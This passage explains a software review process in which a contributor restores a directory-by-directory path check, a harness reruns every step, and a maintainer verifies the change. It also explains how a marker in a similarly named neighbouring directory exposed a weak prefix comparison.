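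The contributor restores the directory-by-directory check and submits a new version. The harness repeats every step on this version in new sessions, rather than only rerunning the failed test. A maintainer then reads the whole change, asks the other component's developers whether the claim about their component is true, and decides whether to approve that exact version.

The tests caught this flaw because someone had thought to put a marker in a neighbouring directory whose name starts with the same characters. If the only marker had been in `/etc`, the first version would have passed every automatic check, and the maintainer would have had to spot the weak comparison by reading the code.
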